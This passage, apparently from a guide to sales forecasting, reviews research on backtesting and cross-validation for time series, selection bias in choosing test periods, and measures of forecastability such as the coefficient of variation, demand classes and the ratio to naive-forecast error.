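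Seven of the 11 methods were time-ordered: they always test a model on data from after its training period. The other four were forms of ordinary cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the rest, including later data. In shuffled cross-validation the parts are random sets of observations, and in blocked cross-validation they are runs of consecutive observations.

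Repeated holdout gave the best estimates overall. It picks ten random dates, trains on a stretch before each date and tests on a shorter stretch after it, so it is a rolling-origin test with a sliding window and random origins. A single split into training and test data also did well.

The results depended on whether a series was stationary, meaning that its average, its variability and the relation between nearby values stay the same over time. Shuffled cross-validation ranked first on the 31 stationary series, with repeated holdout second, but was among the worst methods on the other 31.

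Cross-validation generally underestimated the error. Suppose sales rise by 2 units a month, from 100 to 198 over 50 months, and a planner trains a decision tree to predict each month from the one before. In shuffled cross-validation, a month with sales of 150 usually has neighbors with 148 and 152 in the training data, so the tree misses by about 2 units. But a tree can't predict a value higher than any it trained on. If the planner trains it once and uses it for the next 12 months, its forecasts stop at 198 while sales climb to 222, and the average error is 13 units. A backtest that trained on the first 38 months and tested on the last 12 would also have given an average error of 13 units.

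Time-ordered methods generally overestimated the error. A likely reason is that they train on less data than the final model will have.

None of the 62 series records retail sales. They cover subjects such as water use, solar radiation, share prices and river flow, nearly all at half-hourly to daily intervals. The shortest has 949 observations, which would take 79 years to collect from monthly sales. A longer version of the study, *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* (2020), extends the comparison to 174 real series. It also favors repeated holdout for series that change over time, but recommends blocked cross-validation for stationary ones.

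### When ordinary cross-validation works

Time-ordered tests use little of a short history, so planners would benefit from ordinary cross-validation if it were safe to use. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that it can be safe for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series only from a fixed number of its own past values.

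Suppose such a model forecasts each period from the two before it. The eight-period series used earlier (12, 15, 11, 14, 18, 13, 16, 12) then gives six rows. The first row has 12 and 15 as inputs and 11 as the value to predict, the second has 15 and 11 as inputs and 14 as the value to predict, and so on. Cross-validation can test all six rows, each time fitting the model to the other five. A rolling-origin test whose first origin is period 4 starts with only two training rows and tests the remaining four.

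Cross-validation requires the model's errors to be uncorrelated, so that one period's error gives no information about the next. This holds if the model is flexible enough to contain the true pattern. A model that is too simple may forecast too low for several months in a row. A test month then lies between training months with similar errors, and the fitted model has already partly adjusted to them. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that cross-validation underestimates the error in this case. They recommend using the Ljung–Box test to check the errors on test data for remaining correlation.

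The series must also be stationary, and the model can't use outside inputs such as prices. Exponential smoothing doesn't qualify, because it works through the history in order and can't skip the months set aside for testing. These conditions exclude most of the methods retailers use, leaving mainly autoregressive models for products with short, stable histories.

Bergmeir and colleagues also found that cross-validation gave better results than time-ordered evaluation in simulations and a real example. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič object that earlier comparisons gave cross-validation several test sets and time-ordered evaluation only one. When they repeated the simulations, cross-validation generally beat a single split on all three types of artificial series. But on one type, repeated holdout and several rolling tests beat cross-validation, so part of its advantage came from testing more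 than once.

Hewamalage and colleagues criticise the study that used real series for choosing models that can't handle changing data without help. A planner could first remove a trend, for example by forecasting month-to-month changes, and cross-validation might then work. The criticism is only partly fair, because the study's list shows such a step for 33 of its 62 series.

*A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) provides a cleaner test, using artificial series whose behavior changes at a controlled speed. Cross-validation estimated the error best when nothing changed, but its estimates deteriorated fastest as the changes grew stronger. On daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015, shuffled cross-validation was again the worst method, and the gap between it and the time-ordered methods was about 10% of the estimated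 error.

Time-ordered tests can't account for a sudden later change either. If a competitor opens next door after the last month of data, every backtest will underestimate the errors that follow.

### How far error estimates were off on sales data

Iyer and Dabbeeru compared LightGBM with a "world model", a neural network that keeps a summary of each item's state and projects it forward one period at a time, given the planned prices and promotions. They also tested the average of the two forecasts. Their retail data were M5, Favorita, six Dominick's categories and Breakfast at the Frat, which holds weekly sales of 55 breakfast items in 77 stores.

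Both models were tuned on early test windows and backtested on later ones. Every data set except Favorita also had a final held-out period, which was 84 days for M5 and 24 weeks for the others. Comparing errors in the backtest and the final period shows how well the backtest predicted the size of later errors.

The M5 error measure for the average of the two forecasts was 71% higher in the final period than in the backtest for bottled juice, 60% higher for cheese and 35% higher for frozen entrees. It was 25% lower for snack crackers and changed by 11% or less on the other four data sets.

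Part of the difference may be seasonal. The Dominick's backtests cover 48 weeks, from December 1995 to November 1996, while the final periods cover only the 24 weeks after that. Still, a planner who used the backtest to set safety stock for bottled juice would have expected much smaller errors than those that followed.

### Picking the best model

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how well ten kinds of backtest choose among 50 models. They used 3,111 series, mostly daily ones from M4, each with at least 500 observations. They used each backtest to choose a model on the first 70% of a series, then used the last 30% to find which model was best.

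The backtests picked the best of 50 models only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. But on a typical series, the chosen model's error was only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's. The 50 models were versions of just 11 algorithms, so several were probably almost as good as the best. The gap could be larger for a planner choosing among very different methods, and every kind of backtest picked models with much higher error than the best on some series.

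The single split did worst, with a typical loss of 0.58%. Shuffled cross-validation had a typical loss of only 0.32%, although it estimated the size of errors poorly. A backtest can still rank models correctly if it underestimates every model's error by a similar amount. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the typical loss was 1.19% for the best kind of backtest and 2.25% for the single split.

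A retailer with a global model also has to decide whether the backtest should include products the model hasn't trained on. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares tests that hold out only later periods with tests that also hold out whole series. Holding out only later periods gave estimates closer to the true error. Holding out whole series led to better model choices when new series appeared later, but worse ones when all the series were familiar. So the better test depends on how often the retailer launches products.

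### Do tuning gains last?

Iyer and Dabbeeru's tuning shows how quickly gains on past sales can disappear. Their procedure changes one setting at a time, such as the number of leaves in LightGBM's trees. It tries each change with one random seed, which fixes the random parts of training, and repeats the promising changes with two more seeds. It keeps the best change only if its average improvement is at least as large as the spread between seeds under the starting settings.

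The procedure made 1,029 runs across the nine data sets and kept 23 changes. The latest tuning window was not used to decide which changes to keep, so it shows whether the gains lasted. The table gives the average error over all nine before and after tuning.

| Model | Windows used for tuning | Next window |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.497 → 0.469 | 0.568 → 0.559 |
| LightGBM | 0.530 → 0.471 | 0.543 → 0.551 |

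Tuning lowered LightGBM's error by 11% on the windows used to choose the settings but raised it slightly on the next window. Nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from Favorita, where tuning lowered the error from 0.922 to 0.580. On Favorita's next window, tuning lowered it only from 0.576 to 0.573.

Across all the runs with three seeds, the correlation between the gain on the tuning windows and the gain on the next window was 0.29 for the world model and 0.05 for LightGBM. A gain on past windows therefore predicted the gain on the next window weakly at best.

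These figures probably understate the value of tuning. The later gain is measured on a single window, and noise in that window weakens the correlation. The calculation also leaves out changes that failed with the first seed, which may have been the easiest to recognise as bad.

The comparison between the two tuned models was not much more stable. The next table shows the world model's error minus LightGBM's, so a positive number means LightGBM was more accurate.

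| Data set | Backtest | Final period |
|---|---|---|
| Snack crackers | +0.115 | +0.156 |
| Soft drinks | +0.025 | −0.078 |
| Frozen entrees | +0.019 | 0.000 |
| M5 | +0.012 | −0.023 |
| Analgesics | −0.003 | −0.054 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | −0.004 | +0.027 |
| Bottled juice | −0.006 | +0.049 |
| Cheese | −0.030 | +0.114 |

The largest lead lasted, but five of the other seven reversed. Those seven leads were all 0.03 or less, so a planner had little reason to rely on them.

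Iyer and Dabbeeru report that the two models and their average ranked in the same order as in the backtest on four of the eight data sets. In their published scores, however, the full order matched on only one data set, or two if the tie for frozen entrees counts. First place matched on four. If the chance of a first-place match were one in three on each data set, four or more would match about a quarter of the time. The backtests therefore gave little guidance on which of the three, all close in accuracy, would be most accurate.

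### One test period or many

A model ranking from a single test period can depend on what happened in that period. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) gives an example from outside retail, forecasting fine airborne dust up to seven days ahead at one monitoring station in Elche, Spain.

The researchers first trained XGBoost on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 2023. Its errors were 23% to 30% lower than the naive forecast's at every horizon. They then ran a rolling-origin test with 47 monthly origins from 2020 to 2023, in which XGBoost's errors were 19% higher than the naive forecast's one day ahead, about the same two to four days ahead, and 7% to 14% lower after that. A seasonal ARIMA model beat both at every horizon, with errors 3% lower than the naive forecast's one day ahead and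 up to 20% lower at longer horizons.

The title overstates the results. The researchers report no single-split score for ARIMA, so the results could show a reversal only between XGBoost and the naive forecast. The rolling test also covers different years from the single split, and its early origins had much less training data. According to the published outline of the program, the naive forecast uses one more day of data than the models do. If the program worked that way, the extra day would help explain XGBoost's poor result one day ahead.

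The study still gives a planner good reason to look at the errors from each origin. At a horizon of one day, XGBoost failed to beat the naive forecast in 34 of the 47 monthly tests, so a single bad month did not cause its poor average.

### Choosing the split date after seeing the results

A single split is less reliable if the forecaster tries several split dates and reports the most favorable result. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) calculates the size of this effect for tests of whether an extra predictor improves a linear model.

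If the date is fixed in advance, a test at the 5% level will show an improvement in 5% of cases where none exists. If the forecaster tries every date between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and picks the best, the rate rises to 15%. With five extra predictors instead of one, it rises to nearly 22%. To keep the rate at 5% with one predictor, the forecaster would have to test the best date at the 1.3% level.

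Hansen and Timmermann tested whether the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds predicts monthly returns on American shares, using data from 1926 to 2010. The gap seemed to improve forecasts if the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. The best start date gave a result significant at the 3.4% level, but after adjusting for the search over start dates, it was not significant even at the 10% level. Another predictor, the dividend yield, was still significant after the same adjustment.

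False improvements are most likely when the test period is short and comes at the end of the data. Longer test periods also make real improvements easier to detect. But sales forecasters often test on the last few months because those months resemble the present.

A rolling-origin test reduces the problem by using many dates, but the planner still chooses the first origin. It is best to choose it before looking at any errors. The planner can then recalculate the averages with the test starting a few months earlier or later, and report all the results.

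### Validation data, held-out data and nested evaluation

Trying many methods has a similar effect to trying many dates, so a backtest needs a held-out period. The planner compares methods and settings on the earlier test months, which are called validation data.

*Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the approximate size of the downward bias in the winner's validation error as

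$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of candidates and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a candidate's score across test windows. $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent windows that would give as much information as the actual ones. It is smaller than the actual number of windows when errors in neighboring windows are correlated.

Suppose 20 methods each have a true mean squared error of 100, and $\sigma$ is 20. With 12 independent windows, the formula gives a bias of 14, which is somewhat too high for only 20 candidates. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected bias is 10.8, so the winner appears to have an error of about 89. If the 12 windows overlap so much that they are equivalent to only four independent ones, the bias is 18.7 and the winner appears to have an error of about 81. In practice, the bias is smaller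 because similar methods make similar errors.

The same paper warns about systems in which a language model repeatedly proposes new features or rules and keeps whichever gives the lowest validation error. The number of candidates can become very large.

A planner with 60 months of sales could hold out the last 12 and use the first 48 to choose a method. With a first training set of 24 months and a three-month horizon, those 48 months give 22 monthly origins. The planner then scores the chosen method on the held-out year. That score is free of the selection bias, but it comes from only one year.

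Nested evaluation tests the choice of method at many dates. At each origin, the planner chooses a method using only the errors known by then and records how well it forecasts the next period. The table shows the results for the three methods in the eight-period example.

| Origin | Method with the lowest MAE so far | Its error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Naive forecast | 5.00 |
| 6 | Mean of all history (tied with the mean of the last three periods) | 2.17 |
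| 7 | Mean of the last three periods | 3.67 |

A planner who followed the backtest at each origin would have had an average error of 3.61. The mean of all history, which performed best in the full backtest, had an average error of 1.77 over the same three origins, but the planner couldn't have known that at origin 5. Three origins are far too few for a reliable estimate, but with a longer history, the same calculation estimates the accuracy the planner can expect from choosing methods this way.

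Nested evaluation needs little extra computing if the planner stores every method's errors at every origin. With 60 months of sales, 20 methods and the same horizon and first training set, the planner makes 680 forecasts from 34 origins. These stored errors are enough to repeat the choice of method at each origin. At month 40, for example, the planner can use errors from origins up to month 37, because later three-month forecasts cover months whose sales aren't yet known.

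A held-out period is no longer a clean test once its results influence a choice. Iyer and Dabbeeru excluded their final periods from tuning but acknowledge that these were not entirely new, since the first version of their paper had scored earlier models on the last 8 weeks, or 28 days for M5. If a planner changes the settings after a poor held-out score, those months become validation data, and the next clean test requires new sales data. If the score is acceptable, the planner should refit the chosen method on the full history, including the held-out months, before using it.

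## What is forecastability, and what do simple statistics say about it?

Forecastability is how much the available history can reduce forecast error at a given horizon, regardless of which model the planner uses. A backtest shows how large the tested methods' errors were, but not whether another method could have done much better. If every tested method misses a product's sales by 30%, the planner may have picked poor methods, or sales may be too irregular for anyone to forecast more closely.

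The statistics planners usually compute before fitting a model, such as the coefficient of variation, are poor measures of forecastability. The ratio of a forecast's error to the naive forecast's error is more useful, but the lowest achievable ratio depends on how the product's sales change over time.

### Error, skill and forecastability

Suppose product A sells an average of 1,000 units a month, and its sales vary independently around that level with a standard deviation of 50. Product B sells an average of 100 units a month. Its sales follow a smooth yearly wave between about 43 and 157, plus independent noise of 10 units.

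| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE when forecasting the average every month | 50 | 41 |
| Lowest achievable RMSE | 50 | 10 |
| Lowest achievable RMSE as a share of average sales | 5% | 10% |
| Reduction the history makes possible | 0% | 76% |

Product A has the lower percentage error, but its history is useful only for estimating the average. Product B's history contains a pattern that can be used to remove three-quarters of the error. Because product B is highly forecastable, an RMSE of 30 on it would be due to a poor model. The same planner might get an RMSE of 50 on product A just by calculating an average.

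### A range of achievable errors

Boylan (2009), in *Toward a More Precise Definition of Forecastability*, defines forecastability as the range of average errors that forecasters can achieve over many periods. The upper end of the range is the error of a simple benchmark, and a business should drop any method that does worse. The lower end is the smallest error any method could achieve. The definition uses averages because a forecaster can always forecast a single month exactly by luck.

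The upper end is easy to calculate. In the full article, reprinted in SAS's *Business Forecasting*, Boylan argues that the naive forecast often sets too low a standard. He suggests a moving average or exponential smoothing for products without trend or seasonality, and a method that includes both trend and seasonality for the rest.

Boylan doubts that anyone can know the lower end for real sales, because a forecaster could try an unlimited number of methods and combinations. For example, a simple chaotic equation can produce a series that looks irregular. Someone who knows the equation can forecast the series well, but a forecaster with only a short plot of it probably couldn't work out the equation.

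Boylan recommends estimating the lowest achievable error by taking the lowest error among many methods and their averages. Five methods give 31 candidates, counting each method alone and every possible average of two or more. The estimate is too high if the best method is missing from the list, and it can be too low because the best of 31 past scores is partly luck.

Some error remains whatever the method. Tichy, in *The Technological Limits to Forecasting*, distinguishes uncertainty that better information and algorithms can reduce from uncertainty that a business must accept. If a product's weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, even a forecaster who knows that mean exactly will have an RMSE of 2 units, or half of average sales. With a mean of 100, the same forecaster's RMSE would be 10 units, or 10% of average sales.

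The lower end also depends on what the forecaster knows. Irregular sales can be forecastable if they follow another series with a delay, or if the planner knows about a coming promotion. In Boylan's supply-chain example, a retailer's high sales in one week tend to continue into the next, and the retailer orders enough each time to bring its stock back up to a target, so its orders vary more than its sales. A manufacturer that sees only the orders will find them harder to forecast than one that also receives the sales figures.

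### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of sales divided by their mean. Planners often use it to separate easy-to-forecast products from hard ones, but it does not depend on the order in which sales occurred.

Suppose one product sells 10, 20, 30 and 20 units in four successive months and repeats this pattern for years. A second product has the same monthly figures in random order. Both have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 7.07, so both have a coefficient of variation of 0.354. A planner can forecast the first product without error by repeating the value from four months earlier. For the second, the best forecast is 20 every month, with an RMSE of about 7.07.

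Gilliland, who has long recommended the coefficient of variation, defends it in SAS's *The "avoidability" of forecast error (Part 2)* as a quick, rough guide. Accurate forecasts are easy to make when the coefficient is very low, and probably harder but still perhaps possible when it is high. He gives the example of a meat company whose hot-dog sales rose every summer and jumped at three American holidays. The coefficient was high, but because the pattern repeated each year, the forecasts were much better than the coefficient suggested.

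The one-way rule holds because the coefficient of variation is the relative error a planner would get by forecasting the average every month. The RMSE of that forecast equals the standard deviation. As long as the level of sales stays the same, a coefficient of 0.05 means the planner can forecast with a typical error of about 5%. A coefficient of 0.8 shows only that the average is a bad forecast. The coefficient is therefore closer to the upper end of Boylan's range.

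Data from one company's products support the view that the coefficient is only a rough guide. Schubert (2012) compared it with the percentage errors of automatic forecasts made 60 days ahead. The coefficient accounted for 30% of the differences in error between products, compared with 38% for sales volume. Many products with a coefficient below 0.5 still had large errors.

Even that relation may be partly arithmetic, because percentage errors and the coefficient both become large when a product sells very little. Schubert also measured only one program's errors, and a better program might have made smaller ones.

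### Trend and seasonal strength

Measures of trend and seasonal strength do take the order of sales into account. A program first splits the series into a trend $T$, a seasonal pattern $S$ and a remainder $R$, and then calculates

$$F_T = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(T+R)}\right) \qquad\qquad F_S = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(S+R)}\right)$$

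Both range from 0 to 1. The repeating series has a seasonal strength of 1 for a four-month season. Product B's seasonal pattern has a variance of 1,600 and its noise has a variance of 100, so its seasonal strength is 1 − 100/1,700 = 0.94.

These measures describe how well a pattern fits the past, and like any measure of fit, they can be high even when the pattern doesn't help with forecasting. If the seasonal pattern is the average for each calendar month, three years of independent monthly sales with no seasonality have an expected seasonal strength of 11/35, or about 0.31. Trend strength can mislead even in a long series. A random walk usually has high trend strength because a smooth curve can follow its past values closely, but the curve doesn't help forecast its future changes.

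Spare parts seldom have much seasonality for seasonal strength to measure. Using four detectors, Chin and colleagues found a yearly pattern in at most 5.3% of the company's parts and 2.4% of the Royal Air Force's.

### The Syntetos–Boylan demand classes

Planners who deal with intermittent demand often sort products by two other statistics. The average demand interval is the average number of periods from one sale to the next, so it equals 1 for a product that sells in every period. The second statistic is the squared coefficient of variation of the amounts sold, leaving out periods without sales. The cut-offs of 1.32 and 0.49 give four classes:

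| | Interval up to 1.32 | Interval above 1.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared coefficient up to 0.49 | Smooth | Intermittent |
| Squared coefficient above 0.49 | Erratic | Lumpy |

A spare part that sold 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 and 2 units has an average demand interval of 3.33 periods, and its nonzero sales have a squared coefficient of variation of 0.17, so it belongs to the intermittent class.

Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005) derived the cut-offs in *On the categorization of demand patterns* to decide when to use Croston's method and when to use the Syntetos–Boylan approximation, a version corrected for bias. They worked out where each method has the lower mean squared error and drew the classes from the result. They objected to the usual practice of defining classes first and then looking for a suitable method.

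For one period, the mean squared error has three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{variance of demand} + \text{variance of the estimate} + \text{bias}^2$$

The variance of demand is the same for both methods, so it has no effect on which is better. The other two parts decide the matter. Consider a product that sells in every period, with average sales $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a smoothing constant of 0.15. Croston's method is then ordinary exponential smoothing, and its estimate has a variance of $0.081\sigma^2$. The corrected version multiplies the forecast by 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.925. This lowers the variance by $0.0117\sigma^2$ but makes the forecast 7.5% too low on average, which adds a squared bias of $0.0056\mu^2$. The correction is worthwhile if

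$$0.0117\,\sigma^2 > 0.0056\,\mu^2, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2} > 0.48$$

Other realistic smoothing constants give similar values, and the researchers settled on 0.49.

Croston's method forecasts too much on average when a product sells less often, so the correction starts to help at lower values of the squared coefficient of variation, $CV^2$. For small smoothing constants, the corrected and uncorrected methods are equally accurate roughly along the curve $CV^2 = 2/I - 3/2$, where $I$ is the average interval between sales. The curve falls from 0.5 when $I$ is 1 to zero when $I$ is 1.33.

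The researchers replaced this curve with a rectangle bounded by the two cut-offs and assigned everything inside it to Croston's method. Heinecke, Syntetos and Wang (2011), in *Forecasting-based SKU classification*, therefore describe the cut-offs as an approximate rule.

The four classes lead to only two choices, Croston's method for smooth products and the corrected version for the other three. The classes don't measure forecastability, because the calculation behind them leaves out the variance of demand, the part of the error that neither method can remove.

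The classes also ignore timing. A part that sells exactly 4 units every third month has an interval of 3 and a squared coefficient of zero. A part that sells 4 units with a probability of one in three each month has the same values on average. Both are "intermittent", but a planner can forecast the first part exactly and can't tell when the second will sell.

Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025) complain in *Why do zeroes happen?* that the original purpose of the four classes has been lost, because many planners sort their products into them and then forecast every product with a machine-learning method for which the cut-offs are irrelevant. The classes can still be useful for describing data. Chin and colleagues used them to group spare parts and compare methods within each group. The company's parts had an average interval of 4.04 months, compared with 8.65 for the Royal Air Force parts and 1.81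 for the M5 products.

### Classifying products by why zeros occur

The average interval also doesn't distinguish weeks with no demand from weeks with no stock. Suppose a product sells every week it is in stock, but is out of stock for 10 of 40 weeks. Its average interval is 40/30 = 1.33, just high enough to classify it as "intermittent", although customers wanted it every week.

Svetunkov and Sroginis try to separate zeros that come from a lack of demand from those caused by stockouts, closures or recording errors. Their program estimates the chance of a sale in each period and flags any gap that would be very unlikely at that rate. It then removes those gaps and classifies the product as intermittent if any zeros remain, or regular if none do. Finally, it fits several statistical models and uses the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity to assign a more detailed type.

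The test works well for products that sell often and poorly for slow ones. At the strict setting the researchers used, it takes a gap of five weeks to flag a product with an 80% chance of selling each week, and 20 weeks to flag one with a 30% chance.

In simulations with five-period stockouts, detection scored 0.98 for products with a 90% chance of a sale and 0.47 for those with a 10% chance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A spare-parts supplier therefore needs stock records to find out why a period had no sales.

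The researchers then forecast the last two weeks of sales for about 31,000 products from a retailer with three shops. The table shows the RMSSE of LightGBM as they added each step.

| Treatment | Mean RMSSE | Median RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| One model for recorded sales | 0.954 | 0.681 |
| Detected stockouts taken into account | 0.925 | 0.674 |
| Separate models for the chance of a sale and its size | 0.665 | 0.464 |
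| Regular and intermittent products also modelled separately | 0.660 | 0.468 |
| Intermittent products also split into smooth and lumpy | 0.664 | 0.467 |

Most of the gain came from modelling the chance of a sale separately from its size, and the classes added almost nothing after that. The test was small, covering two weeks from one origin, and the retailer's data couldn't be used to check whether the detected stockouts were real. But the results give little reason to expect that a planner could learn much about a product's forecast errors from its class.

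### The ratio to the naive error

In *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* (2013), Morlidge proposes a ratio that, like MASE, divides a forecast's error by the naive forecast's, but takes both errors from the same periods. He also asks how low the ratio can go, and summarises a derivation by Paul Goodwin.

Suppose sales are a constant level $\mu$ plus independent noise $\varepsilon_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The best forecast is $\mu$, and its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$. The naive forecast carries over last month's noise, so its error is

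$$y_{t+1}-y_t = \varepsilon_{t+1}-\varepsilon_t$$

The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to $2\sigma^2$. The lowest possible ratio of mean squared errors is therefore 0.5. For the RMSE it is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, and the same figure holds for the MAE if the noise is normally distributed.

Goodwin's full formula allows the underlying level, which he calls the signal, to change:

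$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}{2\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{change in signal}) + (\text{mean change in signal})^2}$$

A steady trend lowers the bound. If sales grow each month by one standard deviation of the noise, the ratio can fall to 1/3.

Morlidge sees no excuse for a ratio above 1. A company that reorders whatever it sold last month is in effect using the naive forecast, so a forecast worse than that has no value for its stock control.

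### What Morlidge found at real companies

Morlidge first calculated the ratio, using the MAE, for products at two companies.

| | Consumer goods | Consumer durables |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 124 | 880 |
| Periods | 52 weeks | 28 months |
| Ratio below 0.7 | 2% | 9% |
| Ratio above 1 | 27% | 26% |

Almost no ratios were below 0.5. He concluded that 0.5 is a practical lower limit even for products with trends and seasons, because complicated patterns are also harder to forecast.

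In a larger 2014 study, Morlidge collected nine samples from eight businesses, covering about 17,500 products with an average of 29 periods each. Only 5% of products had a ratio below 0.5, and 52% had a ratio above 1. The median ratio ranged from 0.94 to 1.06 across the samples.

Part of this poor showing comes from using absolute errors, since at least a third of the sales figures were zero. Suppose a part sells one unit in 20% of months and none in the rest, with each month independent of the others. Forecasting the true average, 0.2, gives an MAE of 0.32. The naive forecast is off by one unit whenever two successive months differ, which happens 32% of the time, so its MAE is also 0.32. The ratio is therefore 1, even though no forecast of average sales could be better. With squared errors, the ratio is 0.5. Morlidge himself warned in a 2015 article that absolute errors mislead for intermittent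 demand.

Morlidge also examined 334 monthly industry series from the M3 competition, forecast one month ahead by 24 methods. Each method did worse than the naive forecast on 32% to 50% of the series, which he found striking. But each comparison used a single month, so luck had a large effect. If sales are a constant level plus normal noise, even a forecaster who knows the true level will do worse than the naive forecast in 35% of months, which is about the lower end of Morlidge's range.

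He estimates that using the naive forecast in the bad cases would have cut the average ratio from 0.78 to 0.58. That is too optimistic for the same reason, since the forecaster would have had to know in advance which cases would be bad.

Across about 11,000 products with two years of monthly forecasts, the ratio tended to fall as the coefficient of variation rose, and products with steady sales often had ratios above 1. A planner who uses the coefficient to measure difficulty would expect the opposite. Volatile products may have more seasonal swings and promotions to forecast, while the variation in steady ones may be mostly noise. Morlidge couldn't identify the cause, but suggests that needless manual changes or overfitted models may have worsened the forecasts of steady products.

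### When the level of sales drifts

Goodwin's bound assumes a forecaster who knows every change in the level before it happens. Real levels often drift for reasons nobody can foresee, such as customers slowly moving to a competitor. When they do, the lowest achievable ratio rises above 0.5.

Suppose the level follows a random walk, and each month's sales equal the level plus independent noise. Let the noise have variance 1, and let $q$ be the variance of the monthly change in the level. The forecaster can see sales but not the level.

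Let $p$ be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the level just before a new sales figure arrives. Combining the old estimate with the new figure in the best way reduces the uncertainty to $p/(p+1)$. The level then moves again, which adds $q$. Once there is enough history, the two effects balance:

$$p = \frac{p}{p+1} + q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^2 - qp - q = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}$$

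The best forecast's mean squared error is $1+p$, the new noise plus the uncertainty about the level. The naive forecast's error consists of one change in the level and two noise terms, so its mean squared error is $2+q$. The lowest achievable ratio is

$$\frac{1+p}{2+q}$$

Exponential smoothing reaches this ratio if its smoothing constant is $p/(1+p)$.

| $q$ | Best smoothing constant | Lowest ratio, squared errors | Lowest ratio, absolute errors | Goodwin's bound, squared errors |
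|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

(The column for absolute errors assumes normal noise and normal changes in the level.)

As the level becomes less stable, Goodwin's bound falls while the achievable ratio rises. The formula is correct, but it assumes a forecaster who can foresee every change in the level, so it doesn't show what a planner can achieve. For a product with $q = 1$ and a ratio of 0.93 for absolute errors, a planner can improve the forecast only by finding information beyond the sales history. Morlidge's standard would still class much of that product's error as avoidable, because it treats any error above a ratio of 0.5 that way.

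The drift matters more at longer horizons. With $q = 0.1$, the lowest ratio for squared errors is 0.65 one month ahead and 0.68 three months ahead.

A short history seldom shows which row of the table applies. The correlation between successive monthly changes in sales is $-1/(2+q)$, or −0.50 for a constant level and −0.33 for $q = 1$. With 36 months of data, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.12 to 0.14, so the planner often can't tell a product with a constant level, whose lowest ratio is 0.50, from one with $q = 1$, whose lowest ratio is 0.87.

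### Seasonal products

Seasonality, by contrast, can lower the ratio far below 0.5, because the naive forecast misses every seasonal rise and fall. For the repeating series of 10, 20, 30 and 20, the lowest ratio is zero. For product B, the yearly wave adds about 429 to the naive forecast's mean squared error and the noise adds 200. The best forecast has a mean squared error of 100, so the lowest ratio is 100/629 = 0.16.

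A planner who gets a ratio of 0.5 on such a product may think the forecast is close to the limit but still have more than three times the lowest achievable squared error. Regular ordering cycles have a similar effect. If a customer places a large order every second month, the naive forecast is wrong every time.

The seasonal naive forecast is a better benchmark for these products. If the seasonal pattern and the level stay fixed, its error consists of two noise terms a year apart, and the lowest ratio is 0.5 again. If the level drifts, the seasonal naive forecast misses a full year of changes, and its mean squared error rises to $2 + 12q$ for monthly data. With $q = 0.1$ and a known seasonal pattern, the lowest ratio is then 1.37/3.2 = 0.43.

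A planner therefore cannot interpret a ratio without knowing which naive forecast it uses and roughly how the level and the season behave. Comparing ratios across similar products is safer than comparing them with a universal limit of 0.5 or 0.7.

### Forecast value added

A business can improve its forecasts without knowing the lowest achievable error. One way is to measure forecast value added, which is the reduction in error from each step of the forecasting process, starting from the naive forecast. SAS recommends it for finding steps that make the forecast worse or don't improve it.

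Suppose a company's software produces a forecast, a planner adjusts it, and a sales meeting changes it again:

| Step | MAE | Value added by the step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 40 | |
| Software | 32 | +8 |
| Planner's adjustment | 35 | −3 |
| Sales meeting | 37 | −2 |

The final forecast beats the naive one, with a ratio of 0.93, so comparing it only with the naive forecast would not reveal a problem. The breakdown shows that the company would have done better to use the software's forecast unchanged, which had a ratio of 0.80. To make this comparison, the company has to save the forecast after every step and score all the saved forecasts on the same months.

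Morlidge points out that forecast value added has no lower limit attached, so it can't show how much improvement is still possible. A negative value in one company also doesn't mean that planners should never adjust forecasts. Boylan cites a pharmaceutical company where managers' adjustments made the software's forecasts of intermittent demand more accurate. The managers presumably knew things about their customers that weren't in the sales history.

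## Can entropy and dependence measures show forecastability before a model is fitted?

Entropy and dependence measures use the order of past sales, which the coefficient of variation ignores. They can show that a history contains a pattern before the planner fits any model, and large groups of series that score as more forecastable tend to have smaller errors. They are a weak guide to single products. In a test on 47,992 monthly series, the rank correlation between one such measure and later accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.13. Most also use only the product's own history, so a product can score as unforecastable even if a promotion calendar would explain most of its sales.

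### Spectral entropy

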